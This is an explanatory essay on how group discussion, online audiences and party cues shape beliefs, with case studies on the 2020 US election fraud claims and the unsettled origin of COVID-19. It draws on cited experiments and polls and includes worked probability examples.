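*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 people from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Participants met in groups from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives were more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, adds that even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme and more alike, so participants were not just conforming in public.

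Psychologists call this group polarisation, meaning that people who lean the same way tend to lean further after talking to each other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the three researchers, gives two explanations. One is that people in such a group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose six people suspect that a gun law has failed. Between them they know eight independent arguments that it failed and two that it worked, but each person knows only three of the eight and one of the two. If everyone starts from even odds and each argument changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, each person thinks it 69% likely that the law failed. Once they have shared all ten arguments, each thinks it 92% likely. Six people who leaned the other way could likewise get to 8%. Both groups weigh each argument fairly, but they mistakenly treat the arguments they heard as a fair sample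 of all the arguments there are.

Sunstein's other explanation is that people compare themselves with the group. Someone who thought of themselves as a firm conservative may find that the others are firmer, and take a firmer position to keep up. The Colorado experiment can't separate the two explanations, since people heard each other's arguments and opinions at the same time. It was also small, and it dealt with questions of policy and value, such as whether same-sex couples should have civil unions. People may behave differently when they discuss a factual question that has a right answer.

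### Arguments as soldiers

In his 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested another way discussion can go wrong. "Arguments are soldiers", he wrote. Once people know which side they are on, they feel they must support all its arguments and attack any that seem to favour the enemy, and admitting that an opponent has a point feels like treachery.

Yudkowsky traces people's reluctance to criticise their own side's arguments to a distant past in which being on the wrong side of an argument could get a person killed. He offers no experiments, so his idea is best treated as a hypothesis. In biased assimilation, a person sincerely finds their own side's evidence stronger, whereas here someone may see that an ally's argument is bad and keep quiet. If this is common, people would criticise their own side's arguments most freely in private, less freely in front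 of allies, and least freely when opponents are listening. They would also argue better about disputes in which they have no side. In the text on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky advises people teaching rationality to take political examples from Louis XVI's France.

The habit would make a lopsided set of arguments more misleading. Suppose all six critics of the gun law have noticed that one of their eight arguments relies on a table with a counting error. If nobody mentions it, each may take the others' silence as a sign that the table is sound, and the group can then be more confident than any of its members has reason to be.

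### Exchanging numbers

Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola ran an experiment in which partisans shared answers without arguing. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) describes how groups made up entirely of Democrats or entirely of Republicans answered factual questions that had numerical answers, such as how much unemployment had changed under Obama. Participants then saw answers from others in their group and could revise their own. According to *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023), there were 560 participants from each party, and the researchers paid them according to their accuracy.

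Individual answers in these groups became 35% more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together, although neither party saw the other's answers. On Sunstein's account, the groups should have moved apart.

In an invented example, five Republicans estimate a number whose true value is 12. Their estimates are 10, 12, 14, 20 and 44, which average 20. Whether discussion makes the group more or less accurate depends on who is willing to move towards that average.

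| Who moves halfway to the average | New estimates | New average | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10, 12, 14, 20, 44 | 20 | 8.8 |
| Everybody | 15, 16, 17, 20, 32 | 20 | 8.0 |
| Only the two who are furthest out | 10, 12, 14, 20, 32 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
| Everybody except the person who said 44 | 15, 16, 17, 20, 44 | 22.4 | 10.4 |

On neutral questions, people with better estimates tend to revise them less, perhaps because they recognize that they know the subject. This helps the group, as in the third row. On political questions, the worry was that the strongest partisans would be the most mistaken and the least willing to revise their estimates, as in the last row. The groups still improved, which suggests that this either didn't happen much or wasn't enough to prevent the improvement.

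Echo chambers may still be harmful. Becker points out that his participants had a reason to be accurate, and that a group that wants to stir up controversy may behave differently. Exchanging estimates doesn't always help on neutral questions either. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the outcome depends on the combination of how the first estimates are spread out and how centralised the network is, meaning how far a few people's answers reach everyone else. A popular commentator with a bad estimate can mislead a whole audience, which no single person could do in Becker's groups.

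### A climate chart with party symbols

Mixed groups ought to do better still, since each side can supply what the other has missed. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) tested this in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* with 2,400 people, half liberal and half conservative. Participants saw a NASA chart of Arctic sea ice and forecast the amount of ice in 2025. NASA projected a decline, but many people had read the chart as showing that the ice would grow. At first, about 61% of conservatives and 74% of liberals got the direction right.

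Some participants then had two chances to revise their forecasts alone. Others belonged to networks of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, in which each person saw the average forecast of four others before revising. In some networks participants saw only this average, in some they also saw the logos of the two parties below it, and in some they also saw whether the four others were liberal or conservative.

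Sloane reports in *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* that 88% of conservatives and 86% of liberals in the networks without party information ended up with the right direction. Centola told Sloane that the improvement "vanished completely" when party logos were on the screen, even though the logos gave participants no information about the ice.

The researchers also measured how far each forecast was from NASA's projection of about 4 million square kilometres, and these supplementary figures are less dramatic. The table shows how much the average error fell, in millions of square kilometres.

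| | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Revised alone | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Mixed network, no party information | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Mixed network, party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Mixed network, others' politics shown | 0.57 | 0.58 |

By this measure, conservatives learned as much with the logos as without them, and liberals seem to have learned more when they could see the others' politics. (One unusual group pulls down the liberals' figure of 0.26; the median was 0.35.) The two measures can disagree because a person who lowers a forecast from 9 million to 7 million has moved closer to the truth but still expects more ice. So party symbols may have stopped some people from switching between "more ice" and "less ice", the politically loaded part of the answer, without stopping them from learning. That reading fits Yudkowsky's hypothesis quite well, but it comes from one question, and the differences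 between the networks and the people who revised alone were often small enough to be chance.

Guilbeault and colleagues also ran five networks made up only of conservatives and five made up only of liberals, with no party information. The liberals improved, but only 71% of the conservatives got the direction right at the end, compared with 88% in the mixed networks. This fits poorly with the result for same-party groups on unemployment and immigration. However, there were only five networks of each kind, and the right answer on this chart was also the one liberals would have expected. A chart whose right answer went against liberals' expectations might have reversed the pattern. The researchers found no lasting effect on anyone's beliefs about climate change.

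### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 523 registered US voters spent a long weekend at a Dallas hotel for "America in One Room". Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) designed the event to counter both of Sunstein's mechanisms, as they describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*. To balance the pool of arguments, they gave participants briefings checked by experts with opposing views, and had moderators make sure that each group of about 13 covered the case for and against every proposal. The groups also questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. To limit the pressure to conform, the organizers held no votes or shows of hands and collected final opinions in confidential questionnaires. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending.

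The parties had been sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals. Some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), changed as follows.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Require zero-emission vehicles | 6.9 → 6.1 | 3.3 → 3.2 | 3.7 → 2.9 |
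| A Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank on 20 of the 26 proposals. On refugees, both parties moved in the same direction, but Republicans moved further. On vehicles, the shift came mostly from Democrats moving towards the Republican position. Participants moved to the left on four of the five broad topics and to the right on the economy, where Democrats became less supportive of the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group's views hardly changed.

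Facts seem to have played a part in these changes of opinion about policy. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that many Republicans at the event worried that immigrants without legal status paid no taxes and might be a source of crime. In the discussions they heard that such immigrants do pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates, and Republican support for forcing them to return home fell from 79% to 40%. This counts against the view that partisans treat facts only as interchangeable reasons for a position they would hold anyway, because the Republicans would then have accepted the facts and found another reason for their position.

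Ten months later, though, most of the change had gone, and the effects on policy opinions, compared with the control group, "appear to wash out". Participants had gone back to their usual friends and news in the middle of an election campaign. Fishkin and colleagues reply that an event meant to find out what informed citizens think has succeeded even if participants later change their minds. That is a fair defence of such events, but the effect of a weekend's discussion on party gaps doesn't last.

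### What an online audience rewards

Discussion on social media has almost none of these safeguards, and it takes place in front of an audience. In a 2021 paper, Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden analyzed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each extra word about the other side, such as the name of one of its politicians, was associated with 67% higher odds that users would share the post. Facebook users also tended to respond to such posts with the "angry" button. Posts about opponents may also be more newsworthy, so the words themselves may not have caused all the extra sharing. But a politician who looks at which posts do well will still conclude that posts about opponents get shared more.

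Ordinary social media users seem to learn that outrage wins approval. In 2021, William Brady and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users and found that people who received more likes and shares when they expressed moral outrage were more likely to express it later. In two experiments with 240 people on an imitation of Twitter, the researchers controlled which sort of post won approval, and participants learned to choose that sort. People can be outraged by things that are true, but followers reward an attack at once and seldom reward a concession, so people in factual disputes get steady practice in judging arguments by which side they help.

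Arguing online with opponents can also produce good work. *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) found that Wikipedia articles edited by committed people from both political sides were better than those edited by one side or by moderates. The study covered 205,000 topics and used Wikipedia's own quality assessments, which, as Nautilus' *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* explains, consider such things as sourcing and completeness. The same pattern could arise if good articles attract a wider range of editors. But Wikipedia may also make partisanship useful, because an editor who wants a sentence to survive has to write one that opponents can't easily remove under the site's rules on sources, however much allies like it.

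### Crowds as fact-checkers

If mixed groups can catch each other's errors, platforms might use them to check facts. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* compared professional fact-checkers' ratings of news stories with the average ratings of ordinary Americans, who worked separately. Small, politically balanced crowds agreed with the professionals about as well as the professionals agreed with each other, and adding people beyond 26 brought little further gain. Democrats agreed with the professionals more than Republicans did, but agreement alone doesn't show whether Democrats judged the stories better or shared more of the professionals' outlook.

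In that study the researchers chose the stories. When volunteers choose for themselves, they mostly criticise political opponents. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand showed this in 2022 using data from Birdwatch, a Twitter programme in which users wrote notes on misleading tweets and rated each other's notes. Users were more likely to write negative notes about opponents' tweets and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. Party predicted these judgements far better than the content of the tweets or notes did.

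The notes may still have been right. Two groups that each check only their opponents could together catch most of the errors, as long as both are active and somebody neutral decides which notes to publish. If one side is larger, it can vote down accurate notes about its own people. Twitter, now called X, dealt with this by publishing a note only when users who have usually disagreed with each other agree that it is helpful. A volunteer who wants to embarrass an opponent then has to find an error that some of the opponent's supporters will acknowledge.

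### Which features make the difference

Becker's same-party groups improved, so like-minded groups do not always do harm. What people exchange may matter more than whether the group is mixed. A person can change an estimate from 44 to 32 without saying that the other party was right, but that is harder when revising a claim such as "the law failed". The comparison with Colorado is loose, however, because the Colorado groups also discussed different questions and had no prize for accuracy. To isolate the effect of numbers, researchers would have to give like-minded groups the same factual question and let half the groups talk while the others exchanged only estimates.

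Party labels are the only feature here that researchers varied at random while keeping the rest of the discussion the same. The case for hiding them is weaker than Centola's summary suggests, since people still learned when they could see the labels. But hiding them takes little effort and probably helps when a question has a yes-or-no answer and each party has taken a side.

The effect of moderation is harder to judge because the Dallas groups had moderators, balanced briefings, experts and members from both parties, and any of these might have produced most of the result. Privacy evidently doesn't stop people from becoming more extreme by itself, since the Colorado participants did so even in their anonymous answers. An audience of allies looks like the most harmful feature, because it rewards people for attacking and gives them a reason to hide their doubts. An audience that includes opponents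 who can reject a bad claim, as on Wikipedia, seems to have nearly the opposite effect.

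## Beliefs about fraud in the 2020 American election

Few disputed claims have had as much official checking as the claim that fraud cost Donald Trump the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden won Georgia, one of the closest states, by nearly 12,000 votes. Officials in Fulton County, which contains most of Atlanta, counted its ballots by machine, then by hand, then by machine again. According to NTD's *Judge Allows Feds to Keep Seized Fulton County 2020 Ballots*, a firm that reviewed the county's work called its absentee ballot operation "extremely sloppy" but found no sign of fraud. A report on Election Law Blog notes that recounts in Georgia and Wisconsin confirmed Biden's victories and that dozens of legal challenges failed.

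A hand count would expose machines that switched votes, but it can't show whether the person who cast a ballot was entitled to vote, so investigators had to examine those claims separately. Greenberg (2022), in *Most Republicans still falsely believe Trump’s stolen election claims*, quotes a senior official in Trump's own Justice Department who recalled telling him that it had done dozens of investigations and hundreds of interviews, and that the evidence did not support the major allegations. In January 2026, with Trump back in office, the FBI seized more than 650 boxes of Fulton County's ballots and records. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) reported that no earlier investigation had found wrongdoing there and, in June, that the new one had produced no public evidence of any.

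### What each side has believed

A week after the vote, the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand surveyed 617 Trump voters and 1,036 Biden voters for *Examining false beliefs about voter fraud* (Pennycook and Rand, 2021). The table compares their survey with the later polls that Greenberg collected and two polls from 2026, one in Reuters (2026) and one from YouGov (2026).

| When | Claim | Republicans | Democrats |
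|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Trump probably won | 65% of Trump voters | Almost no Biden voters |
| Spring 2021 to June 2022 | Biden was not the legitimate winner | About 70% | |
| April 2026 | The election was stolen from Trump | 63% | 9% |
| June 2026 | The election was rigged | 50% | 9% |

The questions differ, so the lower figure for June 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind after April. Reuters reports that the share of Republicans who call the election stolen has hardly changed in recent years. In the YouGov poll, 66% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement said the election was rigged, compared with 32% of other Republicans.

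### Losers' doubts in both parties

Supporters of a losing candidate usually trust an election less than the winner's supporters do. MIT Election Lab's *Voter confidence* describes winning or losing as the strongest influence on confidence in the count. After 2020, only 22% of Republicans were confident in the national vote count. That share rose to more than 80% after Trump won in 2024 and fell to 52% after the party lost the 2026 midterms, according to NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026).

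Democrats have also lost confidence in vote counts. Declare News' *Republicans, Democrats, Independents All Losing Election Trust* reports that 89% of them expected an accurate count before the 2024 election, and 77% trusted the count after losing. By January 2026, 64% of Democrats trusted the vote count, almost the same as the 65% of Republicans, according to The Daily Beast.

Democrats have often worried about different things than Republicans have. In April 2020, with Trump in office, 87% of Republicans but fewer than half of Democrats were confident about voting that November, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Most Democrats expected the pandemic to keep people from voting. Before the 2026 midterms, many Democrats feared that federal agents would interfere at the polls. NPR reports that this did not happen. Democrats also lost the presidency in 2000 and 2016 despite winning more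 votes. A Democrat could object to the system that allows this without doubting the count.

Thad Kousser, who co-directs the research centre behind the 2024 and 2026 figures, told NPR that asking losers about an election is like asking basketball fans about the referees after an overtime game. Ideally, he would expect confidence to swing by about 10 percentage points. Democrats' confidence fell by close to that in 2024, at 12 points, but Republicans' confidence rose by about 60 points between 2020 and 2024 and then fell by about 30. An ordinary dislike of losing can't fully explain swings that large.

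### How a loss can raise suspicion without wishful thinking

*A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election* (Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager, 2023) tested how people's suspicions respond to a result, using a survey of 1,642 Americans on 4 November 2020, the day after the vote, while six key states were still counting.

In the study described in Dartmouth's *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems*, participants said which candidate they wanted to win and how strongly. They estimated how likely that candidate was to win the true vote (the vote without any fraud) and how likely fraud was to affect the outcome. The researchers then showed each person one of two maps, chosen at random, that filled in the undecided states so that either Biden or Trump won. Participants then answered the questions about fraud again.

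Among supporters of both candidates, belief in fraud rose if their candidate lost on the hypothetical election map and fell if he won. The change was larger in people with stronger preferences. About a third of participants blamed a hypothetical loss almost entirely on fraud.

The researchers reproduced this pattern, which looks like motivated reasoning, with a model that contained no information about which candidate anyone wanted to win. It used Bayes' rule and three beliefs that people held before seeing the map: who would win the true vote, how likely fraud was, and which side fraud would help. The model predicted people's answers accurately. It did better than both models in which people believe what they want to believe and models that left out some of the three beliefs.

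Suppose a voter gives the rival candidate a 20% chance of truly winning, and thinks that if the rival truly loses, there is a 30% chance that fraud will hand the rival victory. Assume that nobody cheats for the voter's own candidate. In 100 such elections, the rival would truly win 20 and truly lose 80, and fraud would reverse 24 of those losses. So before the election, the voter puts the chance of decisive fraud at 24%.

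Officials then announce that the rival has won. They would do so in 44 of the 100 elections, including 20 that the rival really won and 24 that were stolen. The probability of decisive fraud is now 24 out of 44, or 55%. If officials had announced a win for the voter's own candidate, that probability would have fallen to zero. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs.

| Chance that the rival truly wins | Chance of decisive fraud if the rival truly loses | Probability of decisive fraud before the result | After an announced rival win |
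|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 24% | 55% |
| 20% | 2% | 1.6% | 7% |
| 80% | 30% | 6% | 7% |
| 80% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

A voter concludes that the election was probably stolen only if they already believed both that the rival was unlikely to win and that the rival's side might well cheat. Even for this voter, the announcement raises the estimated chance that the rival truly won, from 20% to 45%.

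Beliefs about whom fraud helps also matter. Someone who thought the race was even and that both sides were equally likely to steal a victory from the other would learn nothing about fraud from either result.

The example also suggests why recounts persuaded so few people. Suppose the voter who puts the probability of fraud at 55% expects a recount to confirm a genuine victory 95% of the time and a stolen one 20% of the time. A recount that confirms the result then lowers the probability of fraud to 20%. But if the voter thinks the same dishonest officials will run the recount, and would confirm a stolen victory 90% of the time, the probability falls only to 53%.

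Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues conclude that such responses may be rational, and that correcting one false claim may not be enough while the beliefs that support it remain. However, their model starts with the beliefs people held just before they saw the map. If months of wishful thinking had convinced someone that their candidate couldn't lose, the model would treat that belief as an ordinary prior. Its success is therefore good evidence about how people responded to the map, but weak evidence about how they came to expect victory or fraud.

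These earlier beliefs seem to deserve more attention than any wish at the moment of the announcement, because their effect is larger. Thaler's experiment with true and false messages suggested that wishing a claim were true multiplies the odds a person gives it by about 1.2. That would raise the voter's estimate from 55% to only 59%, while replacing either of the voter's starting beliefs with the alternative in the table would lower it to 7%.

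### Where the expectations came from

Mongrain (2023) notes in *Suspicious Minds* that in both 2016 and 2020, Trump led supporters to expect that he would win easily and that the other side would cheat on an unprecedented scale. The voter with the 55% estimate holds a milder version of both expectations.

Trump's supporters had other reasons to expect him to win. The political scientist Lilliana Mason told Greenberg that many Republicans lived in almost entirely Republican communities and had never heard of anyone who voted for Biden. Many states also counted in-person votes before postal votes, which favoured Biden, so Trump's early leads shrank overnight. Sarah Longwell, who ran focus groups with Trump supporters, met a woman in Georgia who had gone to bed with Trump far ahead and thought the change was crazy. Trump had been linking postal ballots to fraud for months, so the late votes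 seemed to his supporters to confirm his warnings.

But suspicion of elections is older than the 2020 campaign. *The 2020 presidential election and beliefs about fraud* (2021) used national surveys from 2012 to 2020 and found that belief in election fraud was common, stable over time and only occasionally related to party. Claims of fraud during the 2020 campaign therefore reached many people, including some Democrats, who already distrusted elections.

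Mongrain mainly wanted to know whether people who lose unexpectedly are more suspicious than people who saw defeat coming. He used surveys from six presidential elections between 1996 and 2020. In most years, surprise made little difference to what people thought of the election. In 2020, though, losers, independents and even some winners had less confidence in the count if they hadn't expected the result.

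The worked example may explain the change. If a voter thinks a rival who truly lost would have a 2% chance of winning by fraud, the voter should put the chance that fraud decided the result at 0.5% after an expected defeat and 7% after a surprising one. If the voter starts at 30% instead of 2%, those figures rise to 7% and 55%. Surprise should therefore matter mostly when people already think fraud is likely. Mongrain attributes the change to the sustained talk of a rigged election in 2020, which would have made people expect fraud. His surveys can't prove this, because the pandemic and the growth of postal voting also set that election apart.

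### Why better-informed Trump voters believed more

Ignorance of politics does not appear to explain why Trump voters believed the election was fraudulent. Pennycook and Rand found that Trump voters who scored higher on a test of political facts, such as who nominates federal judges, were more likely to believe that fraud was common and that Trump had won. So were those who said they had followed election news closely. Among Biden voters, greater knowledge and attention were associated with less belief in fraud.

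Pennycook and Rand also gave people a few word problems with a tempting wrong answer, which measure whether people stop to think. Among Trump voters, those who did better were less likely to think that Trump had won. Political knowledge, however, went with a wider party gap, perhaps because knowledgeable supporters had heard more of what Trump and his allies were saying. These results come from only 354 Trump voters surveyed once, and they can't show whether attention produced the belief or the belief made people pay attention.

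*Individual Differences in Belief in Fake News about Election Fraud* (Calvillo, Rutchick and Garcia, 2021) reports how, eight days after the election, 376 online workers judged nine false headlines about fraud and other irregularities. Approval of Trump predicted belief in the headlines far better than conservative views did, even after controlling for conspiracy beliefs, education and trust in the media. This suggests that many people accepted the claim of fraud because it came from a leader they trusted. But the belief can also increase approval, since anyone who thinks the election was stolen from Trump has a reason to sympathise with him.

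Nussbaum (2026), in *Why do So Many People Believe the 2020 U.S. Presidential Election was Stolen?*, argues that supporters treated Trump's confident statements as evidence because he seemed familiar, competent and on their side. They also did little checking. Trump's lawyers presented surveillance footage from Georgia as proof that election workers had brought out hidden suitcases of ballots. The better explanation was that the containers held ballots workers had stored for the night. A viewer who never hears that explanation may find the footage convincing without being especially biased.

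### What people saw online

Explanations based on trust and little checking leave open how much contrary evidence people came across. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues examined the web pages that a sample of Americans visited around the 2020 and 2022 elections. They used a language model to identify articles about election fraud and classify whether each one questioned the fraud claims.

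About half of the sample visited no page about fraud. Most of those who did, including most Trump supporters, saw more articles that questioned the claims than articles that didn't. Few people therefore saw only one side online. But Trump supporters saw relatively more unquestioning articles than Biden supporters did, partly because they used different outlets and partly because they chose different articles from the same outlets. They often saw unquestioning articles after sceptical ones, which can undo the effect of a correction.

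Lavigne and colleagues also ran an experiment in January 2021. Half of the participants read a shortened Associated Press article that rebutted five of Trump's claims, and then everyone judged eight statements about the election. The article lowered belief in the false statements by 0.2 points on a four-point scale and raised belief in the true ones by 0.12. It improved judgement among both Trump's supporters and his opponents. A woman in one of Longwell's focus groups said that the vehemence of the denials had made her more certain of fraud, but the experiment gives no sign that most people react that way.

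Rebutting one argument does little to change a belief that rests on several. Talia Stroud and colleagues interviewed 56 people who thought that Trump had probably won, and found that they followed a variety of news outlets and had several theories of how the fraud worked. Stroud told Greenberg that someone with five reasons for suspicion who loses one still has four.

Trump voters seem to have overestimated how much court rulings would change their minds. In Pennycook and Rand's survey, 22% already thought Biden's win was legitimate, and more than a quarter said they would accept it if Trump lost his legal challenges. Another 40% said neither defeat in court nor a concession from Trump would persuade them. Trump lost the cases, but in the polls Greenberg collected, only about a quarter of Republicans called Biden's win legitimate. Trump voters and Republicans aren't identical groups, and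 some people may never have heard about the rulings. Others may have expected to accept a court's decision, then found a reason to distrust the court.

The browsing data leave out television, conversations and the text of social media posts, so Trump's statements could have reached people who never opened an article about them. Following an election on television can also mean hours of hearing from one's own side. This may be why paying little attention to articles appears to help the belief in fraud persist in one study, while in the other, Trump voters who paid more attention to election news believed in fraud more.

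### Rules that voters dislike

Some distrust may come from an election's rules as well as from who wins it. In *Procedural Polarization*, Clinton (2026) used opinion surveys from 2008 to 2024 and a large experiment before the 2024 election. Voters had less confidence in results from elections that used rules they opposed. The effect was largest for voter identification laws, and among Republicans and independents.

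A voter who thinks officials should ask for identification may reasonably regard an election without it as easier to cheat in, whether or not their candidate lost. In the Reuters poll, 95% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats wanted voters to show identification, while 83% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats worried about fraudulent postal ballots. MIT Election Lab says researchers have found no clear causal evidence that rules such as identification laws affect confidence. The two findings are compatible if a law reassures the people who want it and worries those who don't, leaving average confidence much the same.

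Election rules can't explain most of the Republican distrust, though. States changed their laws after 2020, but those changes seem unlikely to have raised Republican confidence from 22% to over 80% in four years and then lowered it to 52% in the next two. Opinions about the rules may also come from party leaders. Republicans who dislike postal voting because Trump called it fraudulent have taken their views of both the rules and the election from him.

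### Whether people meant what they said

Some Trump supporters may have told pollsters that the election was stolen without believing it, as some apparently did about the inauguration photographs. Paying people for correct answers is a poor test of sincerity when they distrust the official source. Graham and Yair used several other ways to discourage insincere answers about the 2020 election, and Lavigne and colleagues cite their work as showing that the beliefs are largely sincere. The political scientist James Fahey found that encouraging Republicans and independents to answer accurately did not reduce the share who endorsed false claims about election fraud.

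These tests can miss people who are determined to support Trump whatever the survey asks. But their results match the repeated interviews by Garrett, Bond and Nisbet, in which people generally believed the election falsehoods they endorsed. Lavigne and colleagues also found that people's answers were steady after the 2020 election. When asked whether there had been thousands of cases of each of six types of fraud, at least 85% gave the same answer from one survey to the next on five of them. Someone who answered only to show support for Trump could also be consistent, so steady answers are weaker evidence than the direct tests.

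A sincere belief may still be vague. Longwell wrote that the idea of a stolen election was "not a fully formed thought" for many Trump voters, who felt sure that something had gone wrong but couldn't easily explain how. When beliefs are this vague, poll answers can depend heavily on the question. In October 2026, YouGov's *Two-thirds of Republicans think there will be enough voter fraud* reported that two in three Republicans expected fraud to determine control of Congress. That same month, *Donald Trump's midterm deception campaign is failing* (Raderstorf and Kaplan, 2026) described another YouGov poll, of 806 voters, as showing that Trump had not convinced even a plurality of Republicans that the election would be fraudulent.

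Only 12% of Trump voters told Pennycook and Rand that they would protest if Biden took office without a concession from Trump. A person could sincerely believe that the election was stolen and still stay at home, since one more protester would hardly have changed the outcome.

### Motive, trust and what leaders said

After losing in 2024, 77% of Democrats trusted the count, compared with 22% of Republicans after losing in 2020. The wish to win can't by itself explain this gap, because Democrats presumably wanted to win in 2024 about as much as Republicans had in 2020, and in the experiment with the maps both sides became more suspicious when their candidate lost. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, conceded the day after the election, whereas Trump still says that he won in 2020.

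The most obvious difference between the two cases is what leaders said. But postal voting also produced unusually large overnight shifts in the vote count in 2020, and Lavigne and colleagues found that Trump supporters were already more suspicious than his opponents that August about five of six types of fraud. They also cite several experiments, however, in which news reports of politicians' fraud claims made people trust election results less. These experiments, along with Mongrain's finding that surprise mattered only in 2020, make leaders' claims the best-supported explanation for the unusual size of the gap.

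The reasons supporters accepted those claims are less clear. They may have trusted Trump or wanted him to be right, and most probably did both. The three-belief model shows that trust and prior beliefs could have been enough, but it doesn't rule out motive, which may have influenced whom people trusted. Insincerity seems to have played a small part.

The 2026 midterms were nearly a test of what happens when a leader accepts defeat. On election night Trump told Fox News that he would accept the results, but within days he asked online whether anybody believed the election had been honest. In the survey that followed, 52% of Republicans trusted the count, many more than in 2020. His milder first response may have helped, but losing control of Congress is also a smaller loss than losing the presidency. Because he changed his position so quickly, nobody can tell how much his supporters would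 have trusted the count if he had continued to accept the results.

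## Beliefs about the origin of COVID-19

The origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled, whereas recounts and court rulings settled who won the 2020 election. The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan, China, in late 2019, and nobody has yet found an infected animal or a laboratory sample that the virus came from. A person who remains unsure may therefore be judging the evidence well, and neither party's usual answer is plainly false.

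### Four different claims

People who say that the virus "came from a lab" may mean quite different things. It helps to separate four claims:

1. The virus passed to people from an animal, perhaps one on sale at a market. Scientists call this spillover.
2. A researcher accidentally caught a natural virus, either in a laboratory or while collecting samples from bats.
3. A virus that scientists had engineered escaped by accident.
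4. Somebody released the virus on purpose.

Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. If the virus's genes show no sign of tampering, that counts against the third claim but not the second, because an escaped natural virus would also show none. The first two claims also overlap. A scientist who caught the virus from a bat in a cave would have caught it from an animal, but most people would blame the research.

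Hardly any official body supports the claim that the virus was engineered. According to a declassified report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2023), all the American intelligence agencies judged that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon, and almost all judged that it was not genetically engineered. The World Health Organization's advisory group of 27 scientists likewise found no scientific evidence that favoured engineering over natural mutation (*Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, 2025). The main dispute is between spillover and an accident with a natural virus, although engineering still has some serious defenders.

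### The evidence for each side

The best evidence for spillover comes from Wuhan's Huanan seafood market. *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19* (Anderson, 2026) describes how the earliest known cases cluster around the market, including cases in people with no known link to it. Swabs that tested positive came mostly from the corner where traders sold live mammals, and swabs from that corner also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, civets and other animals that could have carried the virus. According to NPR's *Animal spillover?*, Michael Worobey, a biologist who led the mapping, put the chance of seeing this pattern by coincidence at "1 in 10,000".

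The Chinese authorities removed the market's animals before anyone tested them. The WHO group concluded that the market played a significant part in the early spread, but that an infected person or animal could have brought the virus there from elsewhere. The closest known relative, a bat virus from Laos, is 96.8% similar to the virus that causes COVID-19, but ODNI would expect a direct ancestor to be more than 99% similar.

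The case for a laboratory origin begins with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which probably has one of the world's largest collections of bat samples. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence reports that some of the institute's researchers probably took inadequate precautions with viruses related to SARS, the disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. In 2018, the institute and American partners asked a Pentagon research agency to fund a project called DEFUSE, which included adding a furin cleavage site, a feature that helps a virus infect human cells, to a SARS-like virus. The agency refused to fund it. The COVID-19 virus has such a site, but no other known close relative does. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist who has argued carefully for a laboratory origin, stresses the resemblance between the proposal and the virus.

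The agencies found no indication that the institute had the COVID-19 virus or a close ancestor before the pandemic. In a declassified email from March 2020, published by ODNI (2026), an analyst also pointed out that coronaviruses can exchange genetic material in nature, so they could have acquired the furin site naturally. But the lack of visible tampering is weak evidence against engineering, because a student at the institute had shown in 2017 that standard methods could leave no trace. Reports that some of the institute's researchers were ill in autumn 2019 are weak evidence either way, because ODNI describes mild symptoms that were mostly consistent with colds or allergies.

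China has withheld evidence that bears on both explanations. WHO (2025) says it asked for hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan and information about safety in the city's laboratories, and received none of them. This secrecy does little to favour one explanation over the other. It naturally makes people suspect a laboratory accident, but a government might also want to hide its failure to control a dangerous trade in wild animals.

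### What official bodies have concluded

| Body | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's advisory group, June 2025 | Animals | Best supported, but inconclusive |
| National Intelligence Council and four other US agencies, 2023 | Animals | Not given in the 2023 report |
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA, January 2025 | Laboratory | Low |
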